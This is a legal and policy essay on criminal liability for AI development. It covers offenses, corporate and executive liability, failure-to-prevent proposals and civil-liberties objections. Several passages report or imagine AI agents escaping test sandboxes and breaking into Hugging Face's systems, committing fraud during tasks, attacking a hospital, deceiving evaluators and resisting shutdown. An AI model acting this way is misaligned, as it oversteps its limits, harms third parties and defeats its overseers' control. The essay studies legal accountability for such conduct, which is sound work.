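Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool made or adapted to create sexual abuse images of children. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Prosecutors do not have to show that the tool has produced an image, or that a child was in danger.

The offense resembles the Budapest Convention's rule on hacking programs in that it depends on a tool's purpose rather than its capabilities. It does not cover a general image model that could produce abuse images if a user got past its filters, but it does cover the same model once somebody has retrained it on abuse images to produce them. The scope of the offense is therefore fairly clear, and very few people have a legitimate reason to retrain a model this way.

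Because creating child sexual abuse images is itself a crime, a developer could not check whether its model would produce them without risking prosecution. Parliament therefore allowed ministers to provide a defense for authorized testing, which could cover AI developers and child protection organizations. Lawmakers could copy this arrangement for models adapted to design biological weapons. It would be much less useful against a general-purpose model whose developer never wanted the dangerous ability, because nobody would have made or adapted the model for that purpose.

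### Chatbots and emotional relationships

A criminal law on AI training could extend far beyond catastrophic risks. As filed for Tennessee's 2026 session, Senate Bill 1493 would make it a felony to knowingly train an AI system to encourage suicide or criminal homicide, to provide emotional support through open-ended conversation, to act as a companion, or to simulate a human being.

The crime would be a Class A felony, the same grade as second-degree murder in Tennessee, with a sentence of 15 to 60 years. A programmer who trained a chatbot to comfort lonely widowers could be convicted even if no one was hurt and no one used it. The maximum sentence would be three times the one Sanders and Casar propose for building a superintelligence.

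Encouraging suicide is dangerous enough that it could justify a narrow offense, but treating friendly conversation as the same crime is much harder to defend. The bill creates an abstract-danger offense, like drunk driving, yet the evidence that companionship is usually dangerous is much weaker than the evidence about alcohol.

Congress has considered a more limited approach. In October 2025, a bipartisan group of senators led by Hawley announced a bill with criminal penalties for companies that let chatbots have sexually explicit conversations with children or encourage them to harm themselves or others (Roll Call, 2025). The bill later reached the Senate's calendar, the stage before a vote by the full chamber (U.S. Senate, *S. 3062*, 2025). Lawmakers may find it easier to agree on such a bill because they already know of young people who died after talking to chatbots, while superintelligence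 is still hypothetical.

### The measures compared

The table covers the five main measures. The entry for the superintelligence bill concerns its permanent bans, not the temporary pause.

| Measure | Banned conduct | Danger required | Fault | Exemptions | Maximum penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with banned abilities | None beyond the abilities | Recklessness | None for research in the sponsors' summary | 20 years; dissolution for companies | Introduced in the Senate |
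| AI Agent Accountability Act | Running an agent that hacks, or failing to safeguard one | Mainly an actual hack; also covers attempt and conspiracy | Knowledge for operators, negligence for developers | Developers with reasonable safeguards | Prison; length unconfirmed | Introduced in the Senate |
| Italy, Law 132, Article 24 | Omitting or failing to update safety measures | Concrete danger to life, safety or state security | Intent or negligence | Non-professional use | Left to the decree | Instruction to the government enacted; decree unconfirmed |
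| UK image-generator offense | Making, adapting, possessing or supplying the tool | None | Depends on the purpose for which someone made or adapted the tool | Authorized testing | 5 years | Enacted |
| Tennessee Senate Bill 1493, as filed | Training AI for companionship, or to encourage suicide or homicide, among other uses | None | Knowledge | Unconfirmed | 60 years | Filed for the 2026 session; outcome unconfirmed |

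## Charging companies, executives and the makers of AI agents

Large companies build frontier models, so anyone prosecuting one of these offenses would first have to decide whom to charge. A company has no mind, so courts need rules for deciding when an employee's crime is also the company's. Those rules work fairly well when an employee breaks the law, but badly when an AI agent does something that nobody at the company wanted.

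### Employees and senior managers

Under respondeat superior, the rule US federal courts use, a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) shows that these limits exclude little. An employee can act within the scope of the job while disobeying orders. Benefiting the company can be a minor motive, and the company need not benefit.

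If an engineer secretly starts a banned training run to help her employer overtake a rival, the company is guilty even if its managers had forbidden the run. Most scholars consider this rule too broad, and some argue that it pushes companies to overspend on compliance. Its defenders reply that employers are best placed to train, monitor and discipline employees.

England's rule is narrower. Its courts traditionally convicted a company of a crime requiring fault only if the culprit was the company's "directing mind and will", usually a director. This made small firms easier to convict than large ones, whose directors seldom handle the details. In 2023 Parliament widened the rule for economic crimes such as fraud, and the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the wider rule to other crimes. As Slabe explains, a company can now be convicted if the culprit was a senior manager using the authority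 of the job. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the organization or a substantial part of it.

The head of training at a frontier AI company would surely qualify. The developer who wrote the one-in-twenty memo might not, so an English prosecutor would need evidence that someone above her had approved the run. An American federal prosecutor could rely on her conduct alone.

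Either rule can deal with most crimes of AI development, because people decide to start a training run, keep a dangerous model or skip a required test.

### Adding up what employees know

A company is harder to convict when no single employee knew enough to be guilty. The leading case is the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller several checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and left with more than $10,000 in cash. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but the Bank of New England reported none of McDonough's until it received a grand jury subpoena.

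The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and two others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The jury convicted the bank and acquitted McDonough and two head tellers. The appeals court approved the instruction because large companies divide knowledge among their staff and should not be able to plead ignorance as a result.

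The case is weaker support than it first appears for convicting a company whose employees are all innocent. The bank's failure also had to be willful, so the jury had to find either that an employee had deliberately broken the rule or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to it. Prosecutors had evidence of both, including a teller's testimony that a head teller had chosen not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

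Few other courts have adopted the theory, according to Diamantis. The D.C. Circuit (2010) rejected it in a civil fraud case against SAIC, a government contractor accused of hiding conflicts of interest. The jury had been free to find that SAIC knowingly made false claims even if no single employee knew about both its government contract and the conflicting work. The court thought this amounted to punishing negligence, and ordered a new trial on the fraud claims.

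At an AI company, one team might know that a model can break out of a sandbox, another that next week's test will have a route to the internet, and a third that the monitoring software is off. Together, these facts amount to a serious danger. But recklessness requires someone to consciously disregard a risk, and combining what the teams knew does not show that anyone did. A prosecutor would do better to ask why nobody was responsible for putting the facts together. A company would find that question especially hard to answer if it had already been warned, as OpenAI had before the Hugging Face break-in.

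### Executives who did not know

The responsible corporate officer doctrine lets courts convict executives who neither took part in an offense nor knew about it. It applies mainly in food and drug law, where Congress has created misdemeanors that require no proof of knowledge.

Joseph Dotterweich ran a company that repackaged drugs and sold them under its own label. Some of the drugs it shipped were mislabeled or below strength. A jury convicted him but not the company, and he received a fine and 60 days' probation. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four, reasoning that Congress could place the risk on a person "standing in responsible relation to a public danger".

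John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, informed him by letter, and found more evidence of rodents when they returned. Park said he had left the problem to subordinates he trusted, but he was fined a total of $250. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to show that he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so. An executive can argue in defense that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

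Austin "Jack" DeCoster and his son Peter went to prison under the doctrine after a salmonella outbreak in 2010. They ran Quality Egg, an Iowa company whose eggs may have sickened tens of thousands of people. They pleaded guilty to misdemeanors without admitting that they had known the eggs were contaminated. A judge sentenced each of them to three months and a $100,000 fine. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld the prison terms by two votes to one. The majority thought the DeCosters were at fault for failing to prevent the contamination, while the dissenting judge would have required proof of a guilty mind.

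Congress could create a similar misdemeanor for AI safety violations. It would cover a chief executive who never read the one-in-twenty memo but could have stopped the run. Executives would then have a reason to ask for bad news, which they have a reason to avoid when an offense requires personal knowledge. A court could reject an executive's claim to have had no control over what the trained model did, on the ground that nobody was forced to run it.

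Three months in prison is a plausible penalty for such an offense, but the 20 years in the superintelligence bill would be very hard to justify for someone who knew nothing. Some legislatures threaten executives with long sentences, but they require more fault. Slabe, who worked on workplace manslaughter laws as a policy adviser in Australia, notes that officers can face up to 25 years in prison under those laws when negligence causes a death.

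### When nobody intended the agent's act

A company is still responsible when its employees use software to commit a crime. Diamantis describes rival poster sellers on Amazon who programmed their pricing algorithms to stop undercutting each other. The algorithms then ran largely on their own, but prosecutors had no difficulty bringing charges because people had agreed to fix prices. If two pricing systems had learned to collude without anyone's help, there would have been no human agreement to prosecute.

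If prosecutors can't find a guilty person higher up, they may charge whoever was closest to the machine. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* recounts that prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers, but charged the backup driver, who had been looking at a streaming device. At an AI company, the equivalent might be an on-call engineer who misread an alert.

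The gap is smaller for crimes of recklessness, because the prosecution need not show that anybody intended the agent's act. Marjorie Knoller kept two large dogs in her San Francisco apartment building despite warnings and about 30 incidents in which they threatened people or other dogs or got out of control. The dogs killed a neighbor in the hallway, and a jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder. In *People v. Knoller*, the California Supreme Court held that the charge required proof that she was aware of endangering someone's life. The dogs' state of mind was irrelevant. A developer who kept running an agent after repeated escapes could be in a similar position if the agent killed somebody.

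Such cases are still difficult to win. Just Security also describes Indiana's prosecution of Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel-tank fire. Prosecutors alleged that executives had known about the design flaw and put savings first, but the jury acquitted the company.

The gap is widest for crimes such as hacking, theft and fraud, which usually require intent or knowledge about the act itself. If an agent steals money while carrying out a harmless task, its developer may have been careless about the agent without intending a theft.

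### Diamantis's repair

Diamantis would let courts treat an AI system's conduct as a company's own if the company controlled the system and claimed substantial benefits from it. Evidence of control includes the power to design, monitor, modify, override or shut down the system. Uber met this test in the Herzberg case because it had designed the self-driving system, could change or stop it, and stood to profit from it. A factory that merely bought a robot it could not modify or switch off would not meet it. *Employed Algorithms* (Diamantis, 2022) argues that a company should answer for an algorithm that meets the test as if it were a human employee.

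This approach is attractive because courts invented respondeat superior and could extend it without waiting for a legislature. A court could well treat the agents' break-in at Hugging Face as OpenAI's act, because OpenAI designed the agents, could stop them, and was using them for its own research.

But that is not enough for a crime, because the hacking statute also requires intent. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis deliberately leaves fault to a separate test and mentions several candidates. For example, fault could depend on whether the company's culture encouraged the crime, or on what an average company of the same kind would have been thinking in the circumstances. Diamantis's own method is to infer a company's state of mind from its pattern of conduct. *The Extended Corporate Mind* proposes counting the algorithms that help a company think as part of its mind.

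Slabe objects that respondeat superior ignores a company's precautions. That is a fair criticism of the current rule, and Diamantis agrees that the rule measures fault badly, but the test based on culture would let a jury consider the precautions. Slabe's stronger objection is that a pattern of conduct may be hard to prove. Investigating what thousands of agents did is expensive, and a company whose first serious incident is a catastrophe may have no pattern.

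Instead of looking for a pattern, a court could treat the agent's written plans as evidence of the company's own intent, as it would treat an employee's plans. The company would then be guilty of an intentional crime no matter how hard it had tried to prevent it. That would be harsh. It would also be misleading, because the main complaint against the company would be that it had failed to control its agent.

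### Slabe's failure-to-prevent offense

Slabe would make that failure itself a crime, modeled on section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, if an employee or other associate of a large organization commits fraud intending to benefit it, the organization is guilty unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. This applies even if no senior manager knew about the fraud.

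For AI, the prosecution would have to prove that:

- an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute
- the defendant developed and deployed the system, whether for the public or for internal use.

The company could then avoid conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Nobody would have to decide what the AI system intended. The trial would mostly be about the company's safeguards, and Slabe thinks the company should bear the burden of proof because it has the evidence.

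Slabe's offense suits an incident like the one at Hugging Face better than Diamantis's repair does. A jury could ask directly why OpenAI had not applied its monitoring software to the tests. The offense would also be useful after a single disaster. But it needs legislation and, like the workplace safety duty, agreed standards of good practice. Slabe's wording also covers a company that both develops and deploys a system, so it might miss a business that recklessly runs an agent somebody else built.

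### Replacing harm with danger

The offense Slabe proposes is not inchoate, because it requires harm. Slabe asks how many near misses society will tolerate, but a near miss would not be a crime under the proposal. Even the Hugging Face break-in might not meet the threshold for harm if the legislature set it at physical injury or enormous financial loss.

Waiting for harm is also a poor way to deter the largest disasters. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% chance of causing a trillion dollars in damage. The other is more profitable but has a 1% chance of causing five trillion. If the developer must pay for any damage regardless of fault, it has no financial reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

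A negligence rule gives a developer some reason to be careful, since a jury might excuse one that had been. Slabe's defense has the same advantage. But no fine can take more than a company owns, and if an AI system killed most of humanity, there might be no court left to impose one.

A legislature could instead punish a company whose AI system creates a significant risk of serious harm, unless the company proves that it took reasonable precautions. That would be close to Britain's workplace safety duty. Prosecutors would have to discover the risk, and a near miss may leave no victim to complain. They would also have to prove the risk, which may be impossible if experts disagree. The reverse burden of proof seems fair when a company's agents have shut down a hospital, but it is harder to defend when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

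A more practical option is to base the offense on an event that usually comes before the harm. Prosecutors might have to prove that an AI system had escaped the environment its developer confined it to, or had entered someone else's computer without permission. They could often prove this with logs, and jurors would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. OpenAI would have had to justify its precautions as soon as its agents reached the internet, even if they had never found Hugging Face. But a developer could avoid an offense based on escape by never confining its system, so the law would also have to specify which systems need confinement.

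The drafters would not have to treat the AI system as having a mind. Ramakrishnan points out that California's definition of catastrophic risk already includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. California uses the definition to decide what companies' safety protocols must cover, but drafters could borrow the wording for a criminal statute.

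Congress has made it a crime for a company to willfully fail to maintain an adequate program against money laundering, and prosecutors do not have to prove that anybody laundered money. Slabe cites this offense, which was at the center of TD Bank's guilty plea in 2024. An AI version could cover a company that willfully ran dangerous models without an adequate safety program, though a regulator would first have to say what an adequate program contains.

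### Why a company might not test

After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own tests, and found and disclosed three intrusions it had not noticed before. According to Slabe, the company said the test environments had been left unsealed "due to a misunderstanding". If those findings could have led to a prosecution, Anthropic's lawyers might have advised against the review.

Ramakrishnan makes this argument about tort. A company that tests its product carefully can cite the tests as proof of reasonable care. But a victim may also be able to use the results to show that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Companies may therefore be tempted to remain ignorant of the dangers. Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can require them to test their products or report hazards. Ramakrishnan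 thinks the temptation may be stronger for AI developers because they face so little regulation of this kind.

Liability can encourage developers to release models in a riskier way. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may have evidence in its logs that a criminal used the model in a cyberattack, but if it publishes the weights instead, victims may never be able to prove which model the criminal used.

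Criminal law could give developers more reason to avoid testing their agents. Under an offense modeled on the hazardous waste law, a developer whose tests show that its agent is about to endanger a hospital has the knowledge needed for a conviction, while a competitor that ran no tests may not. Executives also can't insure against prison, as they can against many lawsuits. Companies will still test for abilities they want to sell, so the tests they are most likely to skip are those for behavior no customer would pay for, such as deceiving evaluators or resisting shutdown.

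Slabe's wording of the offense gives companies a reason to test, because a company with no test results would struggle to prove that it had taken reasonable precautions. Strict liability would not have this effect, and Ramakrishnan argues that it could make evidence of causation even more damaging to a company, since the victim would no longer have to prove negligence as well.

### Making ignorance a poor defense

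Willful blindness covers some of these cases. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court held that it requires both suspecting the truth and taking deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manager who cancels a test because she expects the model to fail would meet that standard, but a company that never thought of the test would not.

Congress went further in the False Claims Act, the law used against SAIC, by defining "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. The D.C. Circuit explained that Congress wanted to catch the "ostrich-like" conduct of officers who shield themselves from what their subordinates are doing, but not to punish honest mistakes. A similar definition in an AI statute would make it risky for executives to organize a company so that bad test results never reach them.

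The most direct answer is to require the tests. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their models' risks, and that independent experts or officials must check that they do it properly. Ramakrishnan also suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harm or disclose it, and personal liability for directors and officers if a catastrophe follows a failure to hire outside evaluators. Those penalties would apply only after somebody had been hurt, and Ramakrishnan doubts they would be enough.

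Mandatory tests have limits too, because a regulator can require only the tests it has thought of. Developers will often be the first to notice a new danger, so they need to be able to report it without automatically incriminating themselves.

Aviation has had such a system for decades. In December 1974, a TWA jet descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks before, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no national system to warn pilots at other airlines. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of such incidents and removed the names. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. People have sent in well over a million reports,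 which suggests that many will come forward if they feel safe, but the total doesn't measure how many crashes the system has prevented.

Under the Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, a company that finds a violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid most or all of the punitive part of a civil penalty. The agency will also generally not recommend prosecuting the company, although individuals may still face charges. But the policy excludes violations that may have caused an imminent and substantial danger. An AI regulator that copied this exclusion would discourage companies from reporting the most dangerous violations they find.

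A better rule for AI would prevent prosecutors from using a company's report to prove an offense it had already committed by accident, as long as the report was prompt and honest. The rule would not protect later conduct. If a developer reported that her model could escape its sandbox and then ran it again without fixing the problem, prosecutors could use her report to prove that she knew of the danger.

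The protection would have to be firm enough for companies to trust. Thomas Butler, the plague researcher, voluntarily reported his missing vials, and within months he faced dozens of charges over his consulting contracts. An AI company's lawyers would probably bring up his case before letting anyone report a problem to the regulator.

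## Civil-liberties objections to preventive criminalization

Butler's lawyers could say that he had hurt nobody. Some philosophers of criminal law think the absence of harm should matter more than it does, because the state should be very reluctant to punish people for what they or others might do later. These philosophers disagree about when such punishment is justified, and their answers would allow the state to create some AI offenses but not others.

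### Husak's limits on offenses without harm

Douglas Husak, a philosopher at Rutgers University, starts from the fact that punishment is a hardship the state inflicts deliberately. People must therefore deserve it, and nobody deserves it for conduct that is morally permissible. The difficulty with an offense that does not require harm is that some of the people who commit it may have done nothing wrong. Husak, in *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995), proposes five limits:

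- The offense must aim to prevent something that the state could justly make it a crime to cause on purpose.
- The defendant must be seriously at fault with regard to that harm.
- The conduct must really make the harm more likely.
- The conduct must be close enough to the harm. Ordering a disguise for a robbery is too remote.
- People who voluntarily give up their plans should escape liability. Husak supports this one only tentatively.

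His later book on overcriminalization adds that the risk must be substantial and that the ban must actually reduce it.

The limit on which harms a preventive offense may target follows from the idea that risking a result cannot be worse than causing it intentionally. Nobody should go to prison for failing to save money, so the state may not punish conduct just because it makes people less likely to save. An offense meant to stop AI systems from killing people is clearly within this limit. Most of the Tennessee chatbot bill falls outside it, because making a lonely person enjoy spending time with you is not a crime. A ban on AI training meant to protect jobs would also fall outside it, because employers may lawfully replace workers with machines.

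The objection that such offenses punish people who aren't at fault is harder to answer. Husak points out that drunk drivers can be guilty without even being negligent about hurting anyone. An offense of training a large model without a license has the same problem, because it also covers developers who have good reason to think their models are harmless.

A ban's effect on the risk depends on what it covers. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and a government can find their data centers. But a ban on possessing a model that anyone can still download from a foreign website might send people to prison without noticeably reducing the risk.

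Some critics doubt that Husak's theory would restrain legislators much. *Overcriminalization as vulnerable citizenship* argues that new British offenses on terrorism and money laundering are compatible with his limits if their purpose is to protect potential victims from being vulnerable. Everyone alive is a potential victim of an AI catastrophe, so legislators could claim that purpose for almost any AI offense. The requirements of fault and actual prevention would then have to be the main limits on legislators.

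### Answering for another person's crime

Ferzan (2013), in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, reviews Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch's book *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs*. Simester and von Hirsch argue that the state cannot justify criminalizing conduct just by weighing the size and likelihood of a harm against the conduct's value. In their view, adults are responsible for their own choices, so if one person's harmless act leads another to commit a crime, the state needs a reason to blame the first person for it. They find that reason in "normative involvement", which includes urging someone to commit the crime, giving advice or help, and supplying something whose core function is harmful. Supplying a military flamethrower would count, but supplying a car would not, even though criminals often use cars.

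Dennis Baker makes a related objection in *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*. According to the "broken windows" theory of policing, a beggar sitting quietly on the sidewalk signals to criminals that nobody is watching the neighborhood. Baker objects to punishing the beggar for crimes that other people then choose to commit.

On this view, a company that publishes a general-purpose model is no more involved in its users' crimes than a car dealer is in crimes committed with the cars it sells. But someone who retrains a biology model for a subway attack is plainly involved in the killings, as is someone in the extortion that follows when they remove the refusals from a hacking model and advertise it to extortionists.

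Ferzan finds this too narrow. She asks why a prisoner who gives another inmate a homemade knife, knowing that the inmate will stab a guard, should escape blame because he did not want the stabbing. She also cites Andrew Cornford, who asks why people must watch for every danger except the actions of others. Ferzan instead asks whether the person had a good enough reason for creating the risk.

That would let a court consider what a company gained by publishing a powerful hacking model and how many crimes it expected to follow. Both are sensible considerations when a model could help thousands of criminals. But a publisher could not be sure beforehand what a jury would decide, whereas under Simester and von Hirsch's approach people can usually tell in advance whether they risk prosecution.

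### When the AI system acts on its own

The argument about free choice is much weaker if an AI agent attacks a hospital without being told to, because no other person has decided to commit a crime. The developer is more like a farmer who stacks flax beside a railroad, knowing that passing engines throw sparks. Ferzan takes this old example from the legal philosopher Michael Moore.

Simester and von Hirsch's objection assumes that somebody else can be held responsible, but a court cannot try an AI agent. An agent makes plans, unlike a spark, so someone could argue that the attack was the agent's choice. Excusing the developer on this ground could leave nobody to answer for the attack.

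Many incidents will involve both a user's choices and a model's actions. The developer can fairly point out that the attacker who used a model to get into a water facility's network chose to commit a crime. But a user who asks an agent to earn some money, and finds that it has committed fraud, did not choose the fraud.

Harm may also depend on what the developer herself later chooses to do. Simester and von Hirsch say that banning harmless conduct because it might tempt a person into later crimes treats that person like a child who cannot be trusted. A researcher who keeps a dangerous model on an isolated computer and does not intend to release it could raise this objection to a ban on possession.

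R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, gives part of the answer. In a passage Ferzan quotes, he writes that a murder weapon or a set of bomb-making instructions is dangerous in ways its owner "cannot completely control". A thief could copy the researcher's model, or the model could escape without anyone's help. Neither danger depends on her giving in to temptation, so a law that guards against them need not treat her like a child. But the law does need evidence that the kind of model it bans could be stolen or escape.

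### Taking a risk and preparing to take one

Duff regards endangerment as a wrong in itself, different from an attack. Someone who speeds past a school wrongs the children by showing too little concern for their safety, even if none of them is hurt. The developer with the one-in-twenty memo would also wrong the people she endangered, even if her model never escaped.

But Duff objects to some preventive offenses. In *A Criminal Law for Citizens*, he criticizes British legislators for adding crimes to regulatory statutes, so that failing to meet an official requirement becomes an offense. He also criticizes the spread of "ancillary" offenses, which punish conduct that might contribute to a crime or make it harder to detect. An AI law that made every late safety report a crime would be open to both objections.

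Larry Alexander and Ferzan would base criminal law on risk, punishing people for consciously taking unjustified risks whether or not harm resulted. In *Retributivism Refined—or Run Amok?*, a review of their book *Crime and Culpability*, Simons lists two further conditions. The defendant must have been aware of the risk and must have committed the last act that creates it, because until then the person has not put anybody in danger.

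Alexander and Ferzan reject punishment for preparation. In *Risk and Inchoate Crimes* (2011), they point out that people who intend a crime can still change their minds, that their intentions are conditional, and that nobody yet knows what the circumstances will be when they would act. A would-be poisoner who has bought the poison may lose her nerve or find that her victim has moved away.

Their theory supports a reckless endangerment charge against a developer who knowingly connects an escape-prone agent to the internet, but opposes a charge for buying chips for a forbidden project. Whether it supports a charge for training a model depends, as with imminence in endangerment law, on whether the model could escape without any further decision by the developer. Their theory also requires awareness, which would rule out the AI Agent Accountability Act's proposal to convict developers who merely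 "should have known".

The obvious objection to waiting for the last act is that police should be able to stop a bomber before he presses the button. Ferzan agrees that police may intervene earlier, for the same reason that people may defend themselves before an attacker's blow lands. Someone who forms a criminal plan and acts on it has no right to complain when others take it seriously. In her view, this justifies stopping the person, which is different from punishing them.

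### People who break a safety rule safely

A rule that is easy to follow will cover some harmless conduct. Ferzan asks why the racing driver Mario Andretti must obey a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit. Simester and von Hirsch answer that legislators cannot write a perfect rule, that drivers often overrate their own judgment, that it is selfish to accept the benefits of a rule without following it, and that other drivers rely on everyone's compliance.

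Ferzan still objects that even if legislators have no better rule available, that does not justify punishing someone the court knows was safe. She also rejects Duff's argument that a person who breaks such a rule arrogantly claims the right to judge his own safety. She replies that an expert diver may know that a "no diving" sign is not meant for people like him, and that if the wrong is arrogance, the state has charged him with a different offense.

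Duff's argument works better for AI than for diving, because a diver can look at the water, while developers sometimes discover what a model can do months after training it. A company that ignores a licensing rule because it is sure its model is safe is usually claiming knowledge that nobody has. The point about reliance also applies, since competitors will find it hard to keep obeying a limit on training once one of them has broken it.

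Still, a company that trains a model without a license commits a lesser wrong than one that knowingly endangers lives. A legislature that took Ferzan's objection seriously could keep the penalty for unlicensed training modest and require proof of recklessness about the danger for a long sentence, as American hazardous waste law already does.

### Stopping people without convicting them

Replacing punishment with prevention can also be unfair. In *Preventive Justice* (2014), Oxford legal scholars Andrew Ashworth and Lucia Zedner argue that the state must protect its citizens but also treat those it restrains as responsible people with rights. They argue that officials should not be able to avoid the safeguards of a criminal trial by calling a restriction civil. The limits they favor include using the least restrictive measure that will work and letting an independent court examine the evidence.

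British experience supports the civil-liberties objection. The Home Secretary can issue orders that tell suspected terrorists where to live and limit their contacts and travel without a conviction. Hall (2026), the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, reports in *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* that the Home Secretary agreed to have one order quashed because officials had not told her important facts. In three cases since 2011, people under these orders could not get public funding for lawyers at the court review. Hall adds that judges now question the government's factual assessments of security risks only lightly.

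An AI regulator that could halt a training run on secret security grounds would raise the same problems. But a temporary halt is much less severe than a conviction, and the company can resume if the regulator turns out to be wrong. Ashworth and Zedner's preference for the least restrictive measure therefore supports using licenses and stop orders first and prosecuting companies that defy them.

Stop orders can let officials decide case by case what is criminal. Simester and von Hirsch criticize Britain's former anti-social behavior orders, under which a judge wrote special rules for one person, who could be imprisoned for up to five years for breaking them. A regulator would have similar power if it could write special rules for one developer and prosecutors could enforce them. Legislators could avoid most of this problem by setting general rules and limiting what a stop order may require.

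### Possession as a policing tool

Until the 1970s, American police could arrest people they regarded as undesirable for vagrancy, a crime defined so vaguely that being poor in public could be enough. Courts then struck down many of these laws. In *Policing Possession*, Dubber (2001) argues that possession offenses have replaced them and are more powerful, because the sentences are much longer and courts rarely find the laws unconstitutional.

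Possession is also easy to detect and prove. An officer who searches someone for a gun may find drugs instead, and prosecutors then need little more evidence. Some states have convicted people of drug possession without proof that they knew they had anything at all. Dubber describes a New York man who was acquitted of burglary but sentenced to 25 years to life for possessing the stolen goods.

New York had at least 153 possession offenses when Dubber counted them. In 1998, they accounted for 106,565 arrests, almost 18% of the state's total. Only 295 of those cases ended in a verdict, and 129 of the verdicts were acquittals. Of the people arrested, 33,219 went to prison or jail, nearly all of them without a trial. An offense that almost never reaches a jury gets little outside scrutiny. The figures don't show that many of those jailed were innocent, since a person caught with cocaine has good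 reason to plead guilty.

A crime of possessing dangerous model weights could develop in the same way. Police already routinely search phones and laptops, and a program could check every seized device for the files of a banned model. If officers found no evidence of the fraud or drug dealing they had suspected, prosecutors might charge the owner with possessing the model instead. The reverse happened to Steven Kurtz, the artist whose bacteria led to fraud charges, but in both situations the authorities investigate first and find a charge later.

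Supporters of possession offenses can answer that mass imprisonment under drug laws does not make it unjust to ban keeping nerve gas at home. For AI, Dubber's evidence is a reason to keep a possession offense narrow by requiring proof that the defendant knew what the model could do, and to stop prosecutors from adding the offense to unrelated charges as a bargaining tool.

### The fairness of reverse burdens

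Putting the burden of proof on the defendant weakens the presumption of innocence, because a jury may have to convict someone whose explanation could well be true. English courts therefore ask whether a particular reverse burden is reasonable. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), the House of Lords considered two. A man found drunk in his car had to prove that he was unlikely to drive, which the judges thought fair because he knew his own plans and the risk to the public was plain. A man accused of belonging to a banned terrorist group had a defense if he had joined before the ban and had taken no part since. The judges decided by three votes to two that he only had to produce some evidence of this, which the prosecution would then have to disprove, because terrorist groups don't keep membership records he could show a jury and he faced up to ten years in prison.

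In *R v Davies* (2002), the Court of Appeal accepted the reverse burden of proof in Britain's workplace safety law, partly because employers choose to run a regulated business and know what precautions they took. The judges also noted that Davies did not face prison. Parliament has since added prison terms for individuals, so that part of the reasoning is now weaker.

Frontier developers resemble the employer more than the alleged terrorist, although an engineer who has left the company may no longer have access to its logs. A reverse burden would be fairest if it applied only to companies, the only penalty were a fine, and published rules already set out what precautions to take.

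Legislatures can avoid disputes over reverse burdens, which require defendants to prove a defense, by removing purpose from the offense so that neither side has to prove it. Husak asks what use proof beyond a reasonable doubt is if the state may criminalize almost anything. A researcher accused of possessing a banned model would rather have to prove her good reasons than find that they are legally irrelevant. Abolishing reverse burdens would therefore help defendants only if legislatures kept the defenses.

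### Britain's terrorism offenses

Britain has used broad preventive offenses for more than two decades. Section 57 of the Terrorism Act 2000 covers possessing an article in circumstances that reasonably suggest a terrorist purpose. Section 58 covers collecting or possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. Both carry up to 15 years in prison. If a defendant under either section produces some evidence for a defense, the prosecution must disprove it to convict. The offense of preparing for terrorism, in section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, carries up to life in prison but requires proof of terrorist intent.

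Section 58 of the UK's Terrorism Act 2000 does not require a terrorist purpose. In *R v G* (2009), a prisoner with schizophrenia had collected bomb-making information, apparently to annoy the prison staff. The House of Lords held that wanting to annoy them could not be a reasonable excuse, even if his illness explained his behavior. The judges limited the offense to information that by its nature is designed to help terrorists, which excludes a train timetable. A similar limit in an AI offense would exempt most general-purpose models, which is also the drawback of the Budapest Convention's rule on hacking tools.

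Mohammed Gul, a law student, uploaded videos of insurgents attacking British and American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan. A jury convicted him of distributing terrorist publications, another offense under the 2006 Act. In *R v Gul* (2013), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction because the definition of terrorism covers attacks on soldiers in a foreign war. The government said that a senior prosecutor has to approve each case. The justices disliked relying on this safeguard because it leaves an unelected official to decide which conduct within a very broad definition to treat as criminal. An AI law that covered most chatbots would also depend on prosecutors' restraint.

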